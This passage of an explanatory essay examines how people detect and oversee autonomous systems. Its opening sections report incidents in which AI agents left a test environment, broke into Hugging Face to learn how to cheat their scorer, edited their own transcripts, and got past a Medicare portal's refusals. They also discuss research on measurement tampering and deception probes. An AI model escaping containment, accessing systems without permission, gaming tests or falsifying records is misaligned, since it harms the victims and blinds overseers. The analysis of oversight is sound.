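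The decline makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 80. Astra could receive 40 flags because it misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitor still caught 80% of them, or because it misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught only 40%.

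OpenAI's other evaluations support the first explanation, although models that recognize tests can distort those results too. A record that does not depend on the model's reasoning, such as a list of the files it changed, would help settle the question. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could exploit software weaknesses. Agents running on these models left their closed test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not intended the agents to do any of this, and it did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July.

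Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It uses a language model to sort through security data from its own machines, and a combination of signals in those data exposed the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had reached and concluded that it was a system of autonomous agents, but still did not know which model powered them.

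It is less clear how quickly Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Its announcement says only "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests the weekend slowed its response.

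OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach indirectly. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, but that activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

During their investigation, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies made the connection by comparing records each had collected separately.

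### Warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Around 26 May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a server meant for distributing software. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to a test of the same kind as the one in July and found that the agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

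On 5 July the server's failure triggered another alert. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server and took it offline. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize that the message board existed or understand what it meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

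The alert on 27 June was correct, and responders identified its source within OpenAI, so a more sensitive detector would not have changed the outcome. A rule set in advance, such as one that stopped any test in which agents communicated without permission, might have changed it.

OpenAI had also switched off several safeguards for these tests, including the automatic review it uses for its public products. It says the system-level safeguards on those products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. This is plausible, but recognizing a known attack in hindsight is easier than finding an unknown one among thousands of ordinary runs.

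### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face's records showed what the agents did, but were less useful for working out why. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later summary of about 17,600 recovered actions, in which it inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation on 21 July.

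METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reached a different conclusion with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. It found that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into passing them.

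Here, the agents' self-reports added information that Hugging Face's logs could not provide. Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task, then joined it anyway. The explanation still depends on the agents' own words, but it fits their earlier activity on the board, most of which was about ways to cheat the scorer.

### The Medicare portal

The second incident took much longer to become known. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had refused the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

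OpenAI says it learned of the incident in August, during a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face breach. It told the Australian government on 10 September. Services Australia, which runs Medicare's services, reported the matter to the national cybersecurity centre five days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. Albanese disclosed it publicly on 24 September, Australian time, and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify his government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also revealed delays within the government.

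The portal's owners could have detected the breach from the portal's refusals or from the files that, according to officials, the agent wrote to an internal server. But the government learned of the breach from the company responsible for it. Austin's school district, by contrast, had its own recordings of Waymo's cars.

| Event | Who noticed | From which record | Time since the event |
|---|---|---|---|
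| Agents take control of an OpenAI server, 26 June | OpenAI | A network alert, then the server's failure | 1 day to the alert, 9 days to the shutdown |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | Security data from its own machines | At most 5 days |
| The Hugging Face attack, traced to OpenAI's agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Stolen credentials that both companies had identified | 9 days |
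| An agent breaches the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI | A review of past agent activity | 44 to 74 days |
| The Medicare breach, as the government learned of it | Australian government | A notice from OpenAI | 84 days |

Two incidents are too few to show how long detection usually takes. The table also leaves out undetected failures, as it would have left out the Medicare breach in July. That breach was less disruptive than the attack on Hugging Face, which may be one reason it went unnoticed for longer.

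Estimates of the damage also depend on who kept the records. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese's more guarded statement that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, is helping with a forensic investigation, which could check OpenAI's account against the government's own systems.

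### A picture in front of the camera

An agent that controls a computer may be able to alter the records on it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system operates a vault that contains a diamond, and the owners check on the diamond through a camera. If someone steals the diamond and puts a picture of one in front of the lens, the owners see the same thing as if it were safe. If they trained the system by rewarding it whenever the camera showed a diamond, they would reward it as much for the picture as for protecting the diamond.

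Adding cameras makes the deception harder, but a sufficiently capable system might fool them all. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore asked whether people could train the system to report what it knows about the diamond, including anything the cameras do not show.

People can train a reporting system only on questions whose answers they can check. On those questions, a system that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ only when tampering has fooled the people watching, so training cannot easily favour the truthful system.

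*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text-based datasets for testing part of this problem. Each case in a dataset has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In some cases every measurement is positive because the outcome occurred, and in others because of tampering. A detection method has to tell them apart. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection.

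Later researchers tried to detect deception from a model's internal calculations rather than from what it writes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a simple classifier to read those calculations in one of Meta's Llama models. When set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the classifier caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

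By 2026 investigators had a real case to study, the Hugging Face attack. It was investigated by Cotra, who had worked on the vault problem, Greenblatt, who had worked on the 2023 benchmark, and Wijk. They found that agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it actually ran.

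All the observed falsification was small in scale, so it does not undermine the main account of the attack. But the 7% of transcripts found to contain it includes only recognized cases. An auditor could find others by comparing the transcripts with records that the agents could not reach. If 7% of transcripts are partly false, a random sample of 42 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, but the auditor would recognize it only if the outside record covered the altered command.

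OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls, and warns that models may attack the controls. The company using the invoice agent could send a copy of each command to a separate computer as the agent runs it. If the agent falsified its own transcript, it would also have to break into the second computer to hide the discrepancy.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

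Outside evaluators can also work inside a company and examine its records. On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could read transcripts and study unreleased models, which no outside sensor can do. How much they could establish would depend on the terms of their access.

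METR's work at OpenAI that summer shows how much these terms matter. The three investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments, worth about $400,000. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and message-board data, and expanded the collection after the investigators pointed out that it was incomplete.

The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They had far more text than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

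OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so they could not assess why OpenAI responded as it did to the warnings in May and June.

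OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but Koopman's definition of an independent review is meant to exclude this kind of incentive.

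In a comment on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader called for full editorial independence and the level of access that the NTSB has when it investigates accidents. The reader also suggested that if companies would not agree to this, legislators should consider requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents.

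The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also called for deeper investigations, in which independent researchers would determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

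Even with broad access, evaluators who rely on a company's data may not know what is missing. Records from outside the company can help. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from its own logs and from an outside computer that the agents had used. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, describes another 510 files that the agents had stored in public and that a threat-monitoring service collected automatically during the attack. These files span less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

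An evaluator could try to match each of these actions and files to one of OpenAI's transcripts. An action with no match would point to a missing or altered transcript, or to an intruder other than OpenAI's agents. No outside organization is known to have made a similar collection for the Medicare breach, so an evaluator there would have to compare OpenAI's records with whatever remained in the portal's own logs.

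## Does independent sensing bring human oversight back?

Hugging Face's security logs and the cameras on Austin's school buses both helped people find out what an unsupervised system had done. Supporters of independent sensors argue more generally that people can know a system is working only if they have evidence from outside it, and that gathering and judging this evidence is itself human oversight.

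### The argument step by step

1. A system's self-report cannot show that the system works, because one fault can corrupt both its conduct and its report.
2. People therefore need a measurement that does not depend on the system.
3. A measurement shows success only when someone or something compares it with what people intended.
4. If a machine makes the comparison, something has to check that machine too, and the chain of checks can end only with a person.
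5. So a system that people know to be working is under human oversight.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues remark in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that a thermostat looks after itself well until it becomes miscalibrated. If its thermometer reads three degrees too high and the owner sets the thermostat to 20°C, it turns off the heating when the room reaches 17°C, and its display shows 20°C. The display can't reveal the error because it uses the same faulty thermometer as the heating control. A second thermometer would reveal it, but only to someone who looked at it and knew what temperature the owner wanted.

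### Who has argued for something similar

The five-step version is a reconstruction. Several engineers and historians have defended a similar conclusion, but for different reasons.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US defence secretary to make more use of autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) highlighted the report's statement that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". The board also pointed out that a program can act only within the limits of its information, computing time and algorithms, so designers decide in advance how independent a vehicle can be. This gives people influence over the vehicle, but its designers may know nothing about what it later does in use.

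Bradshaw and colleagues quote a similar line from the board's report. They themselves argue that people and machines do best when they work together, because no machine can cope with every situation. That would be true even if every machine's self-report were accurate.

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, says in MIT News' *Robots and us* that he is arguing from 40 years of examples, not "from first principles." Engineers expected Apollo's astronauts to be passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling the moon landings. Undersea vehicles turned out to be more useful when they could communicate with people, even a little. Mindell predicted in 2015 that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century*, he asked who had demonstrated one that was safer.

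We can now answer that question from Waymo's record in the cities where it operates, at least for crashes that cause injuries. Mindell had expected full autonomy only in controlled places such as college campuses and military bases. He was more accurate in expecting people to remain somewhere in the network. According to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025), a Waymo car that can't work out how to proceed stays in control but can request advice from a person.

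The five-step argument is supposed to hold for every system, so a single counterexample would refute it, whereas an argument from examples can still hold despite an exception or two.

Machine Design's *Independent Thinking* comes close to the second and third steps. It proposes an "independent witness" in driverless cars that would compile sensor information, video and control data. Investigators could use this record to judge whether the software had interpreted its sensor data properly and whether its decisions fell within the range that expert drivers consider acceptable. But if the witness only copied data from the car's own sensors, the record would omit anything those sensors failed to detect.

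### Can a system vouch for itself?

A self-report is weaker evidence than an outside measurement, but it is still evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shuttle has a dangerous fault. Its diagnostics detect 90% of such faults and never raise a false alarm. If they find no fault, the chance that the shuttle has one falls to about 0.1%.

Running the same diagnostics a thousand more times would not reduce that figure if they cannot detect the remaining faults. An independent sensor might detect some of those faults. Engineers also need outside evidence to establish the 90% figure. They could get it, for instance, by creating faults deliberately and comparing the diagnostic results with what the shuttle did.

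A stronger objection is that people can have good evidence before the system starts. Rushby argues in *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems* that looking at failures alone cannot make anyone confident that failures are very rare. Engineers also need confidence that the system contains no faults, which they get from its requirements, its visible design and the records of its development. If they have proved a short braking program correct and tested the computer that runs it, they have grounds to expect it to work tomorrow, even if nobody measures anything then.

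Rushby adds that machine-learning software has none of these materials, only its training data. Prior evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of software that drives most autonomous cars.

Evidence about physical parts also goes out of date. Suppose an engineer inspects the shuttle's brakes and finds them in perfect order, and brakes of this type fail at random about once in 1,000 days. The chance that they still work after t days is e^(−t/1000), which falls below 95% after 51 days. The engineer has to inspect the brakes again within 51 days to remain 95% sure that they work, but does not have to watch them all day.

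Sentry, an undersea survey vehicle, runs with occasional human checks. According to Lindzey (2020), people intervene twice even on a perfect dive, first to correct the vehicle's estimate of its position and then, at the end, to tell it to drop the weights that keep it down. In between, it follows pre-programmed survey lines for 8 to 20 hours or more.

So the first two steps are too strong. People need outside evidence at some point, and more when the old evidence no longer applies, but they don't need continuous independent measurement.

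### Comparing a measurement with an intention

The wall thermometer could have an alarm that rings below 18°C. Nobody has to read the thermometer, because the alarm compares the temperature with that limit. The owner's intention still matters through the choice of 18°C, which someone may have made years ago.

The third step shows that a person must have chosen the limit at some time, but not that anyone is applying it now. Choosing the limit is not oversight, because the person who chooses it may never look at what the system does.

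A fixed rule can also differ from what people want. Maarten Sierhuis, a former NASA researcher who led Nissan's work on autonomous cars, asked in an interview with WhichCar how engineers could define which rules a car may break, and when. A checker that enforces "never cross a double yellow line" would report a violation when a car carefully passed a double-parked van, even though most people would approve.

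A person therefore still has to review some of the system's behavior, including cases that the checker passed, such as when a faulty car came to a stable stop in front of a fire engine.

### Who checks the checker?

Suppose a small program compares the shuttle's movements with readings from a roadside sensor. If the program crashes, it raises no alarms, just as it would if every trip were perfect. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about automated industrial plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) asked who notices when the alarm system is not working properly. A second program could check the first, but it would also need checking.

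Supporters of the argument conclude that the chain of checkers must end with a person. Engineers can answer that the chain only has to become reliable enough. Suppose the shuttle fails on one trip in 1,000, and its checker is out of action 1% of the time. Each additional checker watches the previous one and misses 1% of that checker's breakdowns. The last column of the table adds a power fault that disables all the checkers 0.1% of the time.

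| Number of checkers | Unnoticed failures per billion trips, if checkers fail independently | With the shared power fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |

Three independent checkers would leave one unnoticed failure in a billion trips with no person involved, so the chain of checkers does not logically have to end with a person. But if the checkers can fail from a shared cause, adding more of them reduces the risk only up to a point. IDA, a US defence research institute, warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways. The same concern applies when one AI model checks another. It is better to end the chain with a simple checker that engineers can verify thoroughly, like the shuttle's decision module.

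People also make mistakes, as the remote assistant in Austin did when asked about the school bus. Koopman requires independent reviewers to be competent and free of incentives, and someone has to check that they are. If the chain of checks can end with a person nobody checks, it can just as well end with a device that makes fewer errors.

People are still needed because they can decide that the rule itself is wrong. Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that only people bear responsibility for the consequences and decide how much authority to give a machine. This is a good reason to have people set the standard and decide how to respond, even if machines do all the routine checking.

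### Why people struggle to watch for rare faults

Designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. Bainbridge noticed that they then rely on the same operator to check that the automation works and to do any tasks they couldn't automate.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites vigilance research that found even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to monitor for unlikely faults. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but she pointed out that people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

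People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff later found that the difference largely disappeared if people could correct their last answer, so many of the misses may have been hasty responses. An operator who has to stop a moving vehicle often has no chance to correct a hasty response.

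Bainbridge also saw a deeper problem with checking a computer's decisions. Suppose a computer adjusts 40 valves ten times a second. An operator can't recalculate 400 settings a second, so nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an "impossible task". An operator could follow the decisions if the computer used slower, more familiar methods, though these might be less efficient.

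An independent sensor gets around part of this problem. The operator doesn't have to recalculate the valve settings if a separate gauge shows that the pressure is right. This works when people can recognize a good result and see it soon enough. It helps much less with a system that makes 20-year investment decisions.

A good result can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it can do so no longer. Suppose the shuttle's software needs 60% of the available brake pressure to stop in 26.25 metres, and pad wear raises that figure by five percentage points a month. A roadside radar would measure normal stops for eight months while the spare pressure ran out. After that, the stopping distance would grow. To get an earlier warning, someone would have to measure the brake pressure as well as the stopping distance.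 Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor such variables for unusual changes and that they fail obviously.

A person who has to take over after an alarm may be badly prepared. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring may lack that knowledge, and manual skills fade without practice. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, likewise dispute the belief that military automation reduces training needs, arguing that it gives operators additional monitoring tasks.

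### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, at times as a vehicle or a bicycle, and did not correctly predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the car did not alert the driver until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

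The driver had been looking at a phone for about a third of the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

Another sensor on the road would probably not have helped, since the car had already detected Herzberg. The car lacked a person who was watching. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one some months earlier, and the remaining driver's job was much like the one Bainbridge had described.

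Uber also had a camera pointed at the driver. The company could have reviewed the recordings to check whether its drivers were watching the road, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. The camera was independent of both the driver and the driving software, but Uber did not use it to oversee either effectively.

### From finding out to stepping in

The final step depends heavily on the word "know". If people know that a system is working, some of them must have evidence. Unless all of that evidence comes from proofs and tests done before the system started, they got some of it by observing or reviewing the system's conduct, which is what oversight means. So the conclusion is nearly true by definition.

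The conclusion would be false if it were about supervision instead of oversight. Suppose a roadside sensor alerts a remote employee that the shuttle has not begun to brake for a child 40 metres ahead. The employee takes two seconds to look at the screen and one to press the stop button. In those three seconds the shuttle travels 45 metres, so it hits the child before the employee can stop it. The alert can still lead the operator to withdraw the shuttle before its next trip.

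According to WhichCar, Nissan planned to have remote operators oversee as many as 50 cars and intervene when the cars needed help, which Sierhuis called supervision. If one operator divided an hour equally among 50 cars, each would get 72 seconds. For the rest of the hour, a car would depend on its own ability to recognize trouble and ask for help.

Where people draw the boundary of the system also affects what they call it. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. Managers can treat the line as an automated system that someone oversees from outside, or treat the line and inspector as one system that includes a person. Likewise, the shuttle is unsupervised, but the transport service includes people who review its trips. Describing the service this way does not give those people more time to stop the shuttle.

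Independent sensing can help restore oversight, but it restores supervision only if the information reaches someone who is paying attention and can still change the outcome. For example, staff who review a shuttle's recordings every evening provide oversight but not supervision, because they can't intervene during the day's trips.

### A probe, a sealed pump and an automatic shutdown

*Our Robots, Ourselves*, Hathaway's review of Mindell's book, suggests asking where the people are in any supposedly autonomous system, who they are, what they are doing and when. Three cases with different answers show what independent sensors can and can't do.

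The first is a space probe so far away that its radio signals take four hours to reach Earth. If something goes wrong, the controllers' reply cannot arrive for at least eight hours, by which time the probe, moving at 14 kilometres per second, has travelled about 400,000 kilometres. Bradshaw and colleagues cite NASA's Remote Agent, software designed for spacecraft that could not wait for instructions from Earth.

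Controllers can still measure the probe's speed independently. They send it a radio signal of known frequency, the probe returns the signal, and they calculate the probe's speed from the change in frequency. An error in the probe's navigation software would not alter this measurement, but the information is four hours old when it reaches them. They can respond in time to a battery that weakens over several months, but not to a thruster that sticks open for ten minutes, so their oversight of such short faults is limited to reviewing them afterward.

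The second case is a pump that engineers seal into the seabed with a recorder measuring its flow. The recorder is fully independent of the pump, but nobody reads it, so even if the pump works perfectly for ten years, nobody knows that it does. This case refutes the claim that an independent sensor restores oversight by itself, but not the five-step argument, which applies only to systems that people know to be working.

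Someone who retrieves the recorder after ten years can review the whole period at once. The Defense Science Board described a shorter version of this arrangement, in which people processed data from the navy's undersea vehicles only after recovering them. Manheim and Homewood say that reviewing records helps only if reviewers can identify what went wrong.

People also don't have to review every trip. If the shuttle's operator reviews a random 1% of trips, then by the rule of three, there is a 95% chance that the operator will have seen at least one faulty trip by the time about 300 have occurred. That delay may be acceptable if the fault is late braking at an empty bus stop, but not if the fault injures someone.

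In the third case, a sensor shuts a machine down without human action. Suppose a separate pressure sensor on a chemical reactor closes the fuel valve whenever the pressure exceeds a limit. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward choice when stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was essential, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. European machinery law allows for similar arrangements. According to bidt's *Autonomous systems*, the law defines autonomous mobile machinery as having an autonomous mode that ensures all essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator".

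This sensor can prevent an explosion without anyone knowing that the pressure rose. It therefore provides protection without oversight, the reverse of the probe's situation.

Independent sensing also brings back Bainbridge's question about the alarm, because a shutdown device that never acts may be broken. Suppose the device fails silently about once in ten years, and engineters test it every month. A failure then goes unnoticed for half a month on average, so the device is out of action about 0.4% of the time. With yearly tests, the figure is about 5%. If nobody ever tests it, there is a 63% chance that it will fail within ten years. People don't need to watch the reactor in real time to know that its protection works, but somebody has to arrange the tests and respond to the results.

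### Weapons: control of each use or certification beforehand

The difference between oversight and supervision matters especially for weapons, because a review after an attack can't undo it. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous offensive weapons want "meaningful human control" over their use. On a strict version of this view, a person should judge each attack and be able to call it off.

One argument for human control is that circumstances can change after an attack is approved. A warehouse that was a lawful target when planners selected it may be sheltering families by the time a missile arrives. Whoever approves the attack in advance can't account for this unless the weapon can recognize the change or a person can stop the weapon.

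In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air-defence officer, received a warning of an American nuclear attack and judged that it was a malfunction. His decision is a well-known example of human judgment overriding a machine. In Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen point out that he had 30 minutes to decide, whereas today's automated systems make decisions in milliseconds. People who monitor these systems also get bored, and network delays shorten the time they have to act. Leins and Kaspersen conclude that putting a person "on the loop" will often fail, and that it would be more useful to ask whether automation is the right choice.

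Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, agrees that real-time control is often an illusion but draws a different conclusion. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues for "meaningful human certification" before a weapon is used. Senior officials would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. The weapon's makers and the military would separately have to show through rigorous tests that the weapon identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances.

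Cummings supports her case with two attacks in which people were in control. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after mistaking them for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. In 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The planners had meant to hit a warehouse about 500 yards away, but they used faulty maps and did not catch the error in their review.

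The embassy bombing supports the argument's third step. A sensor that compared the point of impact with the coordinates would have recorded a success. Someone had to compare the building at those coordinates with the one the planners had meant to destroy to discover the mistake. A pilot with a few seconds and a heavy workload was in a poor position to make that comparison, which is why Cummings considers final target approval the most meaningful point of control for fixed targets.

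Her proposal is strongest for such targets. She argues that a Tomahawk missile can hit a well-mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away more accurately than a pilot can. For moving or unexpected targets, she accepts that people must still identify the target, because image-recognition software that uses machine learning is too unreliable. She also acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to certify such systems for military or civilian use, since engineers can't predict when the software will misidentify something.

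On moving targets, Cummings and the supporters of human control agreed about the technology of 2019, but they disagree about what should happen if a weapon eventually outperforms people in tests. Cummings thinks commanders would then be obliged to use it. Supporters of human control can reply that tests measure how often a weapon makes mistakes across many attacks, whereas the decision to kill concerns one attack, whose circumstances the tests may not have included.
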